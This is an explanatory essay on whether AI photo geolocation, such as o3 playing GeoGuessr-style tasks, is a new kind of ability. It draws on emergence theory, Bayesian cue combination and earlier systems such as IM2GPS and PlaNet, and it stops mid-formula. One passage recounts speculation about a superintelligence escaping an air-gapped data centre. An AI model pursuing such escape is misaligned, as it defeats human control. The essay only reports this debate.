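# Is AI photo geolocation a new kind of ability, or human pattern detection done better?

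## The photographs that raised the question

Photo geolocation means using what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, without the location metadata that phones and cameras often save in the file. Journalists and investigators do it to check whether a video comes from the place its uploader claims. Far more people do it as a game. Since the spring of 2025, general-purpose AI models have been doing it too, sometimes with pictures in which most people would see no clues to the location. People who have looked closely at the same results disagree about what kind of ability produces them.

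### The game and its players

GeoGuessr is a game that the Swedish developer Anton Wallén released in 2013. It drops the player at a random spot in Google Street View, an archive of panoramic photographs taken by Google's camera cars along the world's roads. The player looks around and, in the ordinary setting, moves along the road for more information before putting a pin on a map to guess the location. A game has five rounds, each worth up to 5,000 points. Stricter settings forbid moving. The strictest also forbids turning and zooming, which leaves one still image and is the closest setting to what an AI model gets when somebody uploads a photograph.

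The score falls exponentially with distance from the true place. The *Beginner's Guide to Geoguessr*, published by the players' site Plonk It, gives a loss of roughly 100 points for a guess 30 km out on a world map, and about half that for a further 30 km when the guess is already 1,000 km off. Those figures fit a curve of about 5,000 × e^(−d/1,500), where d is the error in kilometres. On that curve, a guess 335 km out still scores 4,000 points, and a guess on the wrong continent scores almost nothing. The same error loses far more points on a map of a single country.

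An untrained GeoGuessr player relies mostly on signs and buildings. In Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, Scott Alexander describes a round in which he saw the word "ADULTOS" on a shop and a Spanish-looking church. He thought the trees were too temperate for Latin America and guessed Spain, but the street was in Argentina.

Skilled players use many more cues, which are features of an image that make some answers more likely than others. Bollards, the short posts beside a road, are a favourite because nearly every country has its own design, says Trevor Rainbolt, perhaps the best-known player, in Laughing Squid's *Professional GeoGuessr Explains How He Identifies International Locations While Playing*. He also uses utility poles, street signs and number plates. Google blurs the plates, so players learn what each country's plates look like when blurred. Players can also use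 the on-screen compass to match the road's angle to roads on the map, which sometimes narrows the location from a whole highway to one stretch of it.

Some of the best cues for locating a Street View picture come from Google's own equipment. In *4 posts tagged “geoguessing”*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) shared an account of these cues from Sam Patterson, a competitive player who keeps hundreds of flashcards on details such as road lines, poles and bollards. Players sort Street View pictures by camera generation. The second has low resolution, the third leaves a distinctive blur around the car, and the fourth is the sharpest. Most countries have pictures from only one or two generations, and in India the look of the photography alone can be enough to identify the country. In Nigeria and Tunisia, another car follows the camera car. In Senegal, Montenegro and Albania, the stitching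 software left large rifts in the sky.

Little of this helps with the kind of holiday snapshot that started the argument. A phone picture of a beach shows no bollards and no Google car, so a player who has memorized Street View loses much of their advantage.

### A model and a beach

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Usually, one part of the model divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A language model takes in those lists along with the words of the question and produces an answer a fragment of a word at a time. Developers train the model on enormous numbers of images paired with the text that accompanied them, repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that it predicts the text better. It can learn geography this way without being taught it as a subject, because captions name places and connecting the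 look of the sand to the word "Monterey" helps the model predict them. In later stages, developers also reward answers that people rate highly or that a program confirms are correct.

OpenAI released o3, the model in this story, in April 2025. It writes a long intermediate text before answering. Within days of the release, TechSpot reported that o3 could crop, rotate and zoom in on a picture while writing this text. By then, users were giving it restaurant menus and selfies and telling it to imagine it was playing GeoGuessr.

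Later that month Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, gave o3 a picture of her son on a beach. It showed sand, waves, an overcast sky and, to judge from o3's answer, a kite. The model correctly identified the place as Marina State Beach, on Monterey Bay in California. Piper could not see how the picture held enough information to do that. PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo, Is There Any Hope for Vacation* (2025) reports that surfers told her it did, because the wave pattern, the sky, the slope of the beach and the sand all carry information for somebody who knows coasts. In her article, reposted in full as Kritik Bakis' *AI can now stalk you with just a single vacation photo* (2025), she also acknowledged that ChatGPT does not always get the answer on the first try.

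The answer came with a reasoning chain, a written list of the observations and inferences supporting it. The chain mentioned tan sand, medium surf, a sparse line of low dunes and California's grey winters. Alexander thought it a poor explanation, which seems right, since the sand as described would match many of the state's beaches. The chain supports California much better than it supports Marina in particular, so either it omits the cues that identified Marina or the last step was partly a guess that favoured a well-visited beach.

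Readers of Piper's posts suspected a simpler explanation, that o3 might have got the location from something other than the image, such as the file's metadata, her internet address, or earlier conversations that revealed where she lived. The last suspicion was reasonable. In *Watching o3 guess a photo's location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, Willison (2025) reports that he had to switch off ChatGPT's memory before running his own trials, because the model would otherwise draw on his previous chats.

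### Alexander's six pictures

Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to rule out these explanations in May 2025. He took a screenshot of each picture, pasted it into Microsoft Paint and saved it as a new file, which removes the metadata. He also flipped every image horizontally to make it harder to match against Street View. The first picture came from Street View, and the rest were his own old photographs, which he had never put online. Only one showed a place within a thousand miles of where he was, so his IP address could have helped very little.

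He also used Piper's prompt, which was about a thousand words long. She had built it up by asking o3 after each mistake how it could have avoided it. The prompt required o3 to list what it could see before interpreting anything, name five candidate regions, and argue against its top choice before settling. The prompt probably wasn't necessary, though Alexander thought it mattered a good deal. In *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* (2026), Sean Goedecke ran o3 on 200 outdoor and indoor photographs with both Piper's prompt and a plain one. The median error was 102 km with Piper's prompt and 83 km with the plain one.

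Alexander reported the distance error for the photo of the plain. The other distances below are straight-line estimates between the places named. The points are calculated using the curve above, as if each picture were a round on a world map.

| Picture | o3's guess | True place | Error | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare plain | West of Muleshoe, Texas | Just west of Amistad, New Mexico | 177 km (110 miles) | 4,400 |
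| Rocks and a flag | Just north-east of Gorak Shep, Nepal | Trail from Gorak Shep to Kala Pattar | 2 to 3 km | 4,990 |
| Dorm room | Ohio State University, Columbus | Sonoma State University, California | 3,400 km | 500 |
| Blades of grass | Pacific Northwest, USA | Westland, Michigan | 3,100 km, measured from Seattle | 600 |
| Brown river | Ganges near Varanasi, India | Mekong at Chiang Saen, Thailand | 1,840 km | 1,500 |
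| Brown river, with the year given | Mekong near Phnom Penh, Cambodia | Mekong at Chiang Saen, Thailand | 1,100 km | 2,400 |
| House front | Richfield, Minnesota | Westland, Michigan | 845 km | 2,800 |

Alexander wanted a plain with no features at all, which took some work to find. o3's first answer was the Llano Estacado, a tableland of about 300 by 100 miles on the border of Texas and New Mexico, and the true spot lies inside it. o3 gave the point near Muleshoe only when he pressed for something specific. He thought the reasoning reached the Llano Estacado too fast. When he asked how it knew the elevation, o3 cited the type of grass and the colour of the sky. This is also the only picture that could have been in o3's training data, since Google had published it, though the mirroring makes simple recall less likely.

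For the second picture, Alexander chose one from his own albums that had no vegetation or sky. It showed rocks on a Himalayan trail and, among them, the flag of an imaginary country that he and a dozen or so friends had invented. o3 placed it north-east of Gorak Shep, give or take 8 km. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, a reader called Rappatoni objected that the flag was a clue to the location. He argued that people who carry a flag up a mountain to photograph it tend to be near Everest, and Everest Base Camp is about 3 km north-east of Gorak Shep. Alexander doubted this because o3's reasoning chain referred to the trail, not the camp. The coordinates o3 gave are nearer the camp than the trail, but o3 rounded them to a hundredth of a degree, about a kilometre, so they don't settle the question. Rappatoni's inference is reasonable either way, and if o3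 made it, o3 used a cue about what trekkers do that a person could also have used.

Alexander answered the objection by testing o3 on more photographs of mountains. It recognised the upper slopes of Mount Fuji from a similarly vague picture. But it mistook a close view of Mount Olympus in Greece for a limestone trail in the American Midwest, and its next four guesses were also wrong. When given the whole photograph, it guessed Mont Ventoux in France first and Olympus third. Other readers who repeated the test with their own photographs had equally mixed results.

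The dorm room belonged to a friend's girlfriend, and o3 made no precise claim about its location, offering Ohio State only as a typical example. It dated the picture to between 2000 and 2007, based on the laptop, the clutter and the graininess of the image. Alexander had taken it around 2005.

The picture of blades of grass was a close crop of the lawn at a house he once rented in Michigan. England was o3's second guess and Wisconsin its third.

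The river photograph was a crop of muddy water and very little else, "basically just a brown rectangle" in Alexander's words. o3 ranked the Mekong fourth, at about 10 per cent. Its reason was that dams upstream now trap the silt and have lately turned the lower river bluish green, but the photograph dated from 2008. When Alexander ran the prompt again in a new window with the year added, o3 ranked the Mekong first, though it placed the pin far downstream in Cambodia. (Alexander called that miss over a thousand miles, but in a straight line it is nearer 700.) He could not rule out that information had leaked from the first window to the second. If none had, the first failure came from applying a true and rather obscure fact to the wrong decade.

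The last photograph showed the front of the Michigan house. Alexander included it to see whether o3 could work out a street address from a picture with more detail. o3 named a street in Richfield, a suburb of Minneapolis, Minnesota. It gave that metropolitan area a probability of about 70 per cent, and Michigan and Ontario together about 10 per cent. So o3 did worse on a house than on an empty plain, though most people would expect to do better on the house. Alexander looked up the street in Richfield and found it uncannily like his old neighbourhood, which partly explains the result. A great many Midwestern suburbs have houses with similar details, while very few places are as flat and bare as the Llano Estacado.

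This is weak evidence. Alexander chose the pictures himself, there were only six, and the grass was a crop of the house photograph. Nobody gave the same six to a strong human player. OpenAI has also released several models since o3, so o3's scores are a poor guide to what current systems can do. The test is still a good introduction to the question because the pattern of hits and misses is so odd. o3 placed a private photograph of rocks to within a few kilometres, which it could not obviously have done just by looking up stored pictures, but it also made the ordinary mistake of putting a Michigan house in Minnesota.

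Alexander compared watching o3 to being a chimpanzee in front of a helicopter, but he ended up a little calmer because the cues seemed to be ones that people can understand: vegetation, sky, water and rock. Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat, a group that geolocates images for its investigations, had been calm from the start. In a post that Willison reproduced, he compared using the new models to switching from a hand whisk to an electric one, "just the same job done quicker", and said somebody still had to check the result.

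Higgins's remark is a short version of the continuity view, that AI photo geolocation is a more accurate form of human pattern detection that combines the same kinds of cues more fully. According to the difference view, scale and effort have produced an ability different in kind from the human one.

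## What each side claims and what each predicts

Alexander's chimpanzee comes from an older argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Astral Codex Ten describes speculators who imagine such a system building nanomachines out of simple components, or escaping from a data centre that has no network connection. More sober people answer that these things may be physically impossible, however clever the system is. The speculators reply that a chimpanzee in a tree feels safe from humans because it cannot foresee arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters, and that humans may be just as unable to say what a superintelligence could not do.

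The sober people reply that the step from chimpanzee to human may have been the only one of its kind, because humans can imagine things they cannot do. Nobody can build a starship, but people tell stories about them, so a machine that built one would impress people without baffling them. Alexander felt that watching o3 gave him his first real evidence on the question, and initially it seemed to favour the speculators.

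The comparison confuses failing to foresee something with failing to understand it. One of Alexander's readers separated the two by imagining one chimpanzee that could never understand a helicopter, however patiently someone explained it, and another that could not have invented the helicopter but could follow the explanation and judge whether it was correct. Most people are in roughly the second chimpanzee's position with most technology. The reader felt like neither when he looked at o3's answers, because he thought he might have tried the same sorts of inference himself with enough time. He seems to overestimate himself a little. Still, even if the answers about the beach and the Himalayan rocks are surprising, nothing in them suggests a method that people could not follow if someone explained it.

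Alexander also worried that people get used to a feat and, a few weeks later, dismiss as "simple pattern-matching" something they would have called unbelievable beforehand. This is a fair complaint about the continuity view when "pattern-matching" is stretched to cover any success, because then no success could count against it. The difference view has the same problem when its supporters treat every hit as the first sign of unimaginable abilities and every miss as a reason to wait for the next model. Neither view claims much until its supporters say in advance which results they do not expect.

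### The reply from human skill

Alexander's reasons for calm were that o3 used cues people can understand and that it failed on pictures with too little in them. The evidence for the first claim is thin because it comes from o3's reasoning chains, which can list sensible cues that didn't determine its answer. The chain for Marina State Beach probably did this.

The failures show that o3 isn't magic, but they help less than they seem to in deciding between the two views. Even a new kind of ability would fail on a picture that doesn't contain enough information to locate it. The miss on the Michigan house is better evidence for continuity, because that picture was full of detail. When Alexander revealed the answer, o3 wrote that in hindsight it should have known. He found this very human, but a language model can produce reasons for almost any answer once it has been given one.

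Other readers thought Alexander had underrated what people can do. In Astral Codex Ten's follow-up, Alex Zavoluk told him to watch clips of Trevor Rainbolt, who could make five guesses as good as o3's Nepal answer, in a few seconds each, while talking about something else. Zavoluk thought o3 had not yet matched the top players. He also suspected that it was searching the internet, which GeoGuessr players normally don't do.

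Alexander answered that this should reassure nobody. If Rainbolt can do what his clips appear to show, including some guesses he says he cannot explain, he is as far beyond ordinary people as a helicopter engineer is beyond a chimpanzee. Anyone who failed to foresee Rainbolt will be even more surprised by a superintelligence.

This concession weakens the case for a new kind of ability, because Rainbolt has a human brain and got his skill by practice. If the gap between him and a beginner is as large as the gap between the engineer and the chimpanzee, then a gap of that size can arise without a new kind of mind, and o3's results are not evidence of one. A commenter made the related objection that the average person could not have predicted helicopters, electricity or the atomic bomb either, and that people have lived with surprises of that size since the discovery of fire. On this reading,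 the argument about a leap like the one from chimpanzee to human amounts only to a forecast that things will go on as usual.

The objection undermines the analogy as evidence for a difference in kind, but the analogy still shows that most people are poor judges of what a photograph can reveal. Another reader pointed out that even if geolocation is just easier than it looks, other tasks may be too, so people should be less sure about where AI will stop. That is a good reason for caution in forecasting, but it doesn't bear on whether o3 does what Rainbolt does.

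### What "More Is Different" allows

Both sides so far assume that more of the same ability would still be the same ability. The physicist Anderson (1972) made a well-known argument against this kind of assumption in *More Is Different*. He accepted that everything, including the human mind, obeys the same fundamental laws. But he rejected what he called the constructionist hypothesis, a conclusion many of his colleagues drew from this, that somebody who knew the laws could work out everything else from them. In his view, entirely new properties appear at each level of complexity and need new concepts to describe them, so psychology is not applied biology, nor is biology applied chemistry.

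Anderson's simplest example is the ammonia molecule, a pyramid with one nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The relevant laws are the same for left and right, and so for the pyramid and its mirror image. The molecule shares this symmetry because the nitrogen keeps slipping through the triangle of hydrogens, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. By his figures, hydrogen phosphide, which has the same shape and twice the weight, flips at a tenth of that rate. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody had seen it flip at a measurable rate, though in theory it would flip in a reasonable time. A sugar molecule, with about 40 atoms, never flips, and every one made by a living organism is a spiral twisted the same way.

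The same laws apply throughout this series. Yet a chemist who studies sugar has to know which way the molecule twists, whereas ammonia has no lasting orientation. Anderson thought the change was mathematically sharp in much larger systems, such as crystals and superconductors. It could also be very hard to predict. Physicists took 30 years to explain superconductivity after they had all the fundamental laws they needed.

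Even if AI geolocation is only pattern detection, that does not settle whether it is a new kind of ability, just as knowing that sugar is only atoms does not tell us what sugar is like. A system that combines enough ordinary cues could need a different description from a person who combines a few.

It doesn't follow that any such system has gained a new kind of ability. Anderson argued from worked cases and warned that there may be "no useful parallel" between the simple cases in physics and the truly complex biological and cultural ones. He ended with an exchange in which F. Scott Fitzgerald says the rich are different from us and Ernest Hemingway replies that yes, they have more money. Anderson offered this as a summary of his case, but Hemingway's reply could equally describe the continuity view.

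*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives a stricter account of the word "different". It argues that emergence, the usual name for what Anderson described, requires a new and shorter description of the system that still predicts what the system will do. For example, an engineer can describe water by a few bulk properties, such as mass and pressure, instead of the position and momentum of every molecule. Under this account, emergence does not have to be sudden.

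By this standard, a high score at GeoGuessr is not evidence of emergence. To show emergence, somebody would have to look inside the model and find a compact structure, perhaps something like a map of climates, that replaced thousands of separate facts. Krakauer and colleagues contrast doing "more with less", as a mathematician does in explaining many things with a few ideas, with doing "more with more", adding another idea for each new case. Much of GeoGuessr skill looks like "more with more", in people as well as machines. A model that in effect kept millions of flashcards like Sam Patterson's would be better at the game without being different in Anderson's sense.

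They also point out that training makes emergence harder to establish. A quartz crystal gets its electrical properties without anyone setting its atoms one by one, whereas training adjusts every component of a language model towards a target. If OpenAI trained o3 on GeoGuessr-style tasks, as Alexander's reader Daniel Kang suspected, the case for calling its skill at them emergent is even weaker.

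### Four meanings of "qualitatively new"

People who call AI geolocation qualitatively new may mean any of four things, and each needs its own test.

They may mean that the model uses cues that people cannot learn to use. This is a much stronger claim than saying that people have not noticed the cues. A cue would qualify only if people still could not use it after being told about it and practising. Bollards would not qualify, because people can use them once somebody teaches them how. A qualifying cue might be a difference in colour too small for the eye to see, or a pattern spread so thinly over the picture that no part of it looks informative. To test for one, a researcher would alter the suspected cue and check that the model's answer changed, then train people on the cue and see whether their guesses improved. The people would have to manage without special instruments, since a person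 with unlimited instruments could just use the model.

A different claim is that the model outperforms the best expert even when the expert has ample time. A model can win a timed round just by being faster. Krakauer and colleagues note that calculators have exceeded human arithmetical ability for over a century. But a careful person with enough paper will get the same answer to a long multiplication, so a calculator is not qualitatively new in this sense. A geolocation model would be qualitatively new if experts still did much worse than the model after spending days on each picture.

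"The best expert" is also hard to identify. A surfer might do better than a champion GeoGuessr player on a beach without a road, and a geologist who had worked in the region might do better on bare rock. A fair opponent for the AI on a mixed set of photographs is therefore probably a team. Alexander doubted that any human could have placed Piper's beach or his own rocks, but nobody had tested that claim on a suitable team when he made it.

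Some people take a new kind of ability to mean one that appears abruptly as models grow. This idea often appears alongside Anderson's, but it is separate. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, distinguished the two when he applied Anderson's idea to AI in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022). He used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale and "phase transition" for a sharp one. Uranium undergoes a sharp change, starting a nuclear reaction only when enough of it is packed together, while economic specialization emerges more gradually.

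The way researchers score models can also make improvement look abrupt. Krakauer and colleagues repeat an example about adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) got 1 per cent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. A sum counted as right only if every digit was right. Suppose for simplicity that each answer has three digits and the model gets each digit right independently with probability p. The whole answer is then right with probability p³, and the three scores correspond to values of p of about 22, 43 and 93 per cent. Measured by digits, the gain is about 19 percentage points for each doubling in size between the two smaller models and about 13 between the two larger ones, so the improvement no longer looks abrupt. Krakauer and colleagues report that a follow-up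 study found this kind of smoothing for some abilities, while other researchers have questioned how general it is.

Geolocation has the same problem. Suppose one model misses every location by 400 km, and each of four successors halves the miss, down to 25 km. On the curve given earlier, their GeoGuessr scores rise gradually from about 3,830 to 4,920. On a test that counts only guesses within 30 km, the first four models score zero and the fifth gets full marks. Asking whether a model named the right beach is also a pass-or-fail test, which may be one reason o3's ability seemed to appear suddenly.

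In the remaining sense, an ability can count as new if it is so broad, fast and cheap that its effects differ, even if some person could match each single performance. One of Alexander's readers had picked seeds for a living in southern California. After a few days with a particular plant, he could spot it years later from a car on the freeway, 100 to 200 yards off, mostly by its shade of green. Another reader replied that this was a human skill but an incredibly rare one, and that an AI with enough data could have millions like it, more than any person has time to learn.

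Speed and price work in the same direction. If an expert takes ten minutes over a photograph, a million photographs would take about 83 working years, so nobody asks for it. Steinhardt gives a comparable example from the history of AI, statistical translation, which became practical largely because computing got cheap. The idea dates from 1949, but IBM published its first statistical translation model only in 1988. The model used a collection of 2.87 million sentences, which would have been difficult to handle before the 1980s. A gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, at 2021 prices.

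### What would count against each view

The table lists what a fairly strict supporter of each view should predict. Its comparisons between people and a model should use new, private photographs that neither could have seen before.

| Meaning of "qualitatively new" | Continuity view predicts | Difference view predicts | Result against continuity | Result against difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
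| Cues that people cannot learn | Once somebody isolates a cue, trained people can use it | Some cues that guide the model stay useless to trained people | Altering a cue changes the model's answers, but people cannot use it even after long practice | The model does no better than chance once researchers remove every cue people can learn |
| Better than the best expert with ample time | The gap closes as experts take longer and pool their knowledge | A wide gap remains however long they take | The model keeps a large lead over a team that has days for each picture | The team matches the model |
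| Abrupt appearance as models grow | Typical error falls steadily with size | Error hardly changes, then drops sharply at some size | A sharp drop in distance error between models of closely spaced sizes | Steady gains in distance, with jumps only in all-or-nothing scores |
| Different effects through breadth, speed and price | People do the same jobs faster | People take up uses that were never practical with experts | Many people locate photographs in bulk, or for purposes that hardly existed before | Use stays with the players and investigators who already did this work |

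A person can accept some of the claims in a column without accepting all of them. A supporter of the continuity view can agree that cheap geolocation will have new effects, and many people who think the ability is different in kind would not care whether it arrived suddenly. The rows are also partly independent. A model could beat every expert without using any cue that people can't learn, just by remembering far more ordinary cues and weighing them consistently. But if it did use a cue that people can't learn, it would tend to beat experts on any picture where that cue decided the answer. Sudden improvement isn't necessarily connected to either, because a model can improve suddenly and still be mediocre, or improve gradually until it is better than every human.

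So both views can be right about the same system. A schoolchild can learn every step a calculator performs, but calculators have had effects on engineering and commerce that no number of schoolchildren could have produced. The same may be true of photo geolocation. Eliot Higgins's remark about the electric whisk concerns how investigators do their job, and he could be entirely right that the job is the same. Piper was worried about strangers who could learn where her family was from a single holiday picture. Few of them would have gone to the trouble of hiring an expert, so a model no better than Rainbolt would be enough to justify her concern.

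## How many weak cues add up to a precise location

Scott Alexander showed o3 a photo of a bare plain, and it answered with the Llano Estacado. That region covers about 78,000 of the 149 million square kilometres of land on Earth, or one part in about 1,900. Information theory measures a choice like this in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities, so naming the Llano Estacado took about 11 bits. Picking out a single square kilometre takes about 27.

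Picking one location out of 149 million seems less like magic when described as halving the possibilities about 27 times. But a picture of grass and sky still has to contain enough information for all 27 halvings, and no single feature of it seems to provide enough for even one.

### Multiplying the odds

The standard rule for combining evidence comes from Bayes's theorem. Suppose A and B are two places, and c is a cue such as pale soil. The probability of A, given the cue, is

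P(A | c) = P(A) × P(c | A) / P(c)

Here P(A) is the probability of A before anyone considers the cue, and P(c | A) is the share of photographs from A that show it. Dividing this line by the same line for B removes P(c), the overall frequency of the cue:

P(A | c) / P(B | c) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(c | A) / P(c | B)]

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds on A against B after taking account of the cue. The first bracket is the prior odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the cue is at A than at B. A second cue multiplies the result by its own likelihood ratio, provided the two cues are independent at each place. This means, for example, that among photographs from A, pale soil is no more common in those with dry grass than in the rest. With n such cues,

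posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

*On the Peirce's "balancing reasons rule" failure* (2010) applies the same product to draws of black and white beans from a box of unknown composition. A single draw can be a very weak cue. If the box holds either 60 per cent or 50 per cent white beans, drawing one white bean favours the first possibility by a ratio of only 1.2.

Forty independent cues of that strength, all favouring the same place, multiply the odds by 1.2^40, or about 1,470. That is 10.5 bits of information, nearly enough to pick out a region the size of the Llano Estacado. If the world's land were divided into 1,900 equally likely regions of that size, and every cue favoured the right one by 1.2 over each of the others, the forty cues would raise its probability from 1 in 1,900 to about 43 per cent. Somebody who went through the cues one at a time would find none worth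 mentioning, which may be part of the reason o3's explanations seem too thin to support its answers.

Forty weak cues would not come close to picking out a square kilometre. It would take 104 just to reach even odds, or nine cues with a likelihood ratio of 10 each.

The rule has to compare one place with another, not with everywhere else at once. Johnson (1985), in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods*, examined a scheme that assumed cues were independent both when a hypothesis was true and when it was false. He proved that with three or more competing hypotheses, at most one cue could then change the probability of any one of them. His example was two instruments measuring the same quantity. For any given true value, their errors are independent. But if we know only that the value isn't 5, the two readings rise and fall together, because both follow the true value. Similarly, dry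 grass and pale soil go together across photographs taken outside the Llano Estacado, because deserts often have both.

The figure of 27 bits also holds only if every square kilometre is equally likely to appear in a photograph. If all photographs came evenly from 1 per cent of the land, the task would take about 20.5 bits. Suppose the sand and low dunes in Kelsey Piper's picture had narrowed the location to 400 beaches, leaving under 9 bits to find. If people photographed Marina ten times as often as the typical beach on that list, favouring it would be correct reasoning, though partly a guess, and the prior odds alone would supply more than 3 of the remaining bits.

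### Cues that repeat one another

The cues in a photo may not be independent. A single drought can produce the dry grass, the pale soil and the dusty sky, and a camera with warm colour settings can make everything in the picture look drier than it is. Forty cues linked in this way narrow down the location much less than forty independent ones would.

How much less depends on how far their errors move together. Treat each cue as a noisy reading, give all the errors the same variance σ², and let every pair of errors have the correlation ρ. The average of n readings then has a variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, while the average of m independent readings has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent cues that would be worth the same:

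m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied the general form of this problem in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. According to *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, they considered the case where experts are equally correlated and asked how many independent experts would leave a decision maker just as uncertain as a larger group of correlated ones.

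With a correlation of only 0.1, forty cues are equivalent to about 8 independent ones (40/4.9). Forty independent cues would multiply the odds by 1,470, but these multiply them by about 4.4, which leaves the Llano Estacado with a probability of about 1 in 430.

Adding more cues of the same kind hardly helps. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which here is 10, so even a million cues could multiply the odds by no more than 6.2. Clemen and Winkler found that such limits tend to be "remarkably low". Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, likewise found that when economists' forecasts have equally correlated errors, the gains from averaging them eventually shrink as more forecasters are added.

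For simplicity, these figures assume that all the cues are equally strong and equally correlated, and that the logarithms of their likelihood ratios follow a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with the same spread whichever place is the true one. Under these assumptions, adding the logarithms and dividing by 1 + (n − 1)ρ gives exactly the right total. The ratio of 1.2 is then a typical value, and the ratios in a particular picture may be higher or lower. Even with forty independent cues, the combined factor would fall between about 30 and 67,000 in two photographs out of three, and the cues would favour the wrong one of two places in about 3 per cent of photographs, or about 19 per cent with a correlation of 0.1. The same method can therefore produce both startlingly accurate guesses and silly mistakes, as o3 did on Alexander's pictures.

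Real cues also vary widely in how much they narrow down a location. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao et al., 2026) collects written explanations from top GeoGuessr players and gives the example of short bollards with a vertical reflector and a black cap, found in Austria and the former Yugoslav countries. Those countries cover about 340,000 square kilometres, or one part in 440 of the world's land. If these bollards appeared nowhere else, seeing one would provide nearly 9 bits of information, as much as 33 independent weak cues.

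Another explanation in the same collection places a scene in Argentina, probably in the Córdoba mountains, then uses the angles of the ridge and the road to suggest Provincial Route 1 in San Luis. Naming Argentina takes less than 6 of the 27 bits, and naming San Luis province takes about 5 more. Identifying the road accounts for much of the rest, because a road covers little ground.

Correlation between cues can even help a viewer who understands it. If haze turns both the sky and the soil yellow, each colour is misleading on its own. But the sky's colour also shows how much haze there is, so the viewer can correct for it and work out the soil's true colour.

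By this arithmetic, a few strong cues can produce a precise guess, and so can many weak cues with mostly different causes. The cues that surfers pointed out to Piper, including the waves and the sand, are somewhat related, but together they should still narrow down the location more than the same number of details from one patch of sand.

### The best possible guess

The information in a photograph limits how accurately any system can locate it, however the system combines the cues. Vision researchers study this limit with an ideal observer. *Contributions of Ideal Observer Theory to Vision Research* (Geisler, 2010) defines this as a hypothetical device that performs a perceptual task optimally with the available information. For geolocation, the device would have data on how often each combination of cues appears at each place and would apply Bayes's theorem without error. Nobody can build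 one for the whole world, but the idea is useful because no person or machine with the same information could do better on average, although a lucky guess can beat it on a single picture.

A study of face recognition, *Sensitivity to Information Conveyed by Horizontal Contours*, gives the ideal rule for identifying a face in a noisy image. For each person i, the observer goes through every view j of that person and adds up

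e^(−‖R − T_ij‖² / 2σ²) × P(T_ij)

It then chooses the person with the largest total. R is the noisy image, T_ij is a clean view, and ‖R − T_ij‖ is the distance between them. σ² is the noise variance, and P(T_ij) is the probability of that view appearing. Geolocation could work in roughly the same way, with places instead of people, by comparing the photograph with every picture that could be taken at each place and giving the most weight to close matches and to pictures people often take.

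The limit applies to people and machines alike because it is defined only by the task and the information. But they may not get quite the same information from the same photograph. *An image reconstruction framework for characterizing initial visual encoding* explains that the optics of the eye, the spacing of its light-sensitive cells and noise in those cells all lose some of the light signal before the brain can use it. A model works from the numbers in the file, so it could in principle use a colour difference too slight for the eye to register. This raises the model's limit a little, though a person can recover some of the same information by zooming in or increasing the contrast.

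Knowledge probably matters more than eyesight. *Optimality of Human Contour Integration* compared people with an ideal observer at finding contours hidden in a display. Random noise in people's decisions explained little of the gap between them. Differences in information explained much more, because the ideal observer had the exact settings used to generate each contour, while the participants did not know which kind to expect. A GeoGuessr beginner has a similar handicap, since they can see a bollard clearly but don't know where bollards of that kind are found.

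People already combine cues well in simpler tasks. *Language Processing as Cue Integration* reports that Bayesian models with the right cues and priors have become the best predictors of how people perform in motor control and in visual or multisensory perception, although some researchers argue that the process need not be Bayesian to give those results. This gives the continuity view only limited support, because judging an object by sight and touch is very different from weighing forty faint signs of where a beach is, and someone who is good at the first may be bad at the second.

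### From similar photographs to general models

Three systems, now outdated, show how machines came to weigh cues this way. Their methods are public, so readers can follow each step, which o3's developers have not made possible for o3.

*IM2GPS* (Hays and Efros, 2008) estimates where a photograph was taken by finding others that look like it, a method that *Large-Scale Image Geolocalization* (Hays and Efros, 2015) describes in detail. Hays and Efros collected about 6.5 million Flickr photographs that had map coordinates and were tagged with a place name. Their program reduced each photograph to a set of measurements, including a thumbnail of 16 by 16 pixels, counts of colours and textures, the angles of straight lines, and the rough layout of ground, sky and upright surfaces. For a new photograph, it found the stored one with the most similar measurements and copied its coordinates.

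This method keeps little of the ideal observer's procedure beyond finding the closest match. It still placed 16 per cent of 237 test photographs within 200 km. With a database of only 90 pictures, the closest match was no better than a random one, but with the full database it was 16 times better. Efros told Carnegie Mellon University he was surprised that overall appearance was so closely related to geographic proximity.

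Hays and Efros later roughly doubled the accuracy by adding better measurements and training a classifier to choose among clusters of matches on the map. Only about half of the successes came from recognizing a specific landmark or scene. The rest came from looser resemblance, such as one desert looking like another. Hays and Efros suggest that people may do something similar when they see a tropical beach and remember a trip to Hawaii, without reasoning from the sand and palm trees.

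In *PlaNet*, Weyand, Kostrikov and Philbin (2016) turned geolocation into a multiple-choice question. They divided the map into squares, kept splitting any square that held more than 10,000 photographs, and discarded those with fewer than 50. This left 26,263 cells, so identifying one takes less than 15 bits of information. The cells were small in cities and large in empty country. They trained a neural network on 91 million photographs to estimate the probability that a photograph was taken in each cell. Given a photograph of a fjord, the network could divide its probability between Norway and New Zealand, whereas a system that had to output one pair of coordinates would have no natural way to express that doubt.

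The cues come together in the network's last step. Earlier layers turn the pixels into features, which are numbers f₁, f₂ and so on. Each cell has a weight w for every feature and a constant b. The network multiplies the features by the weights, adds the constant to get a score, and makes the cell's probability proportional to e^score. For two cells A and B, this gives

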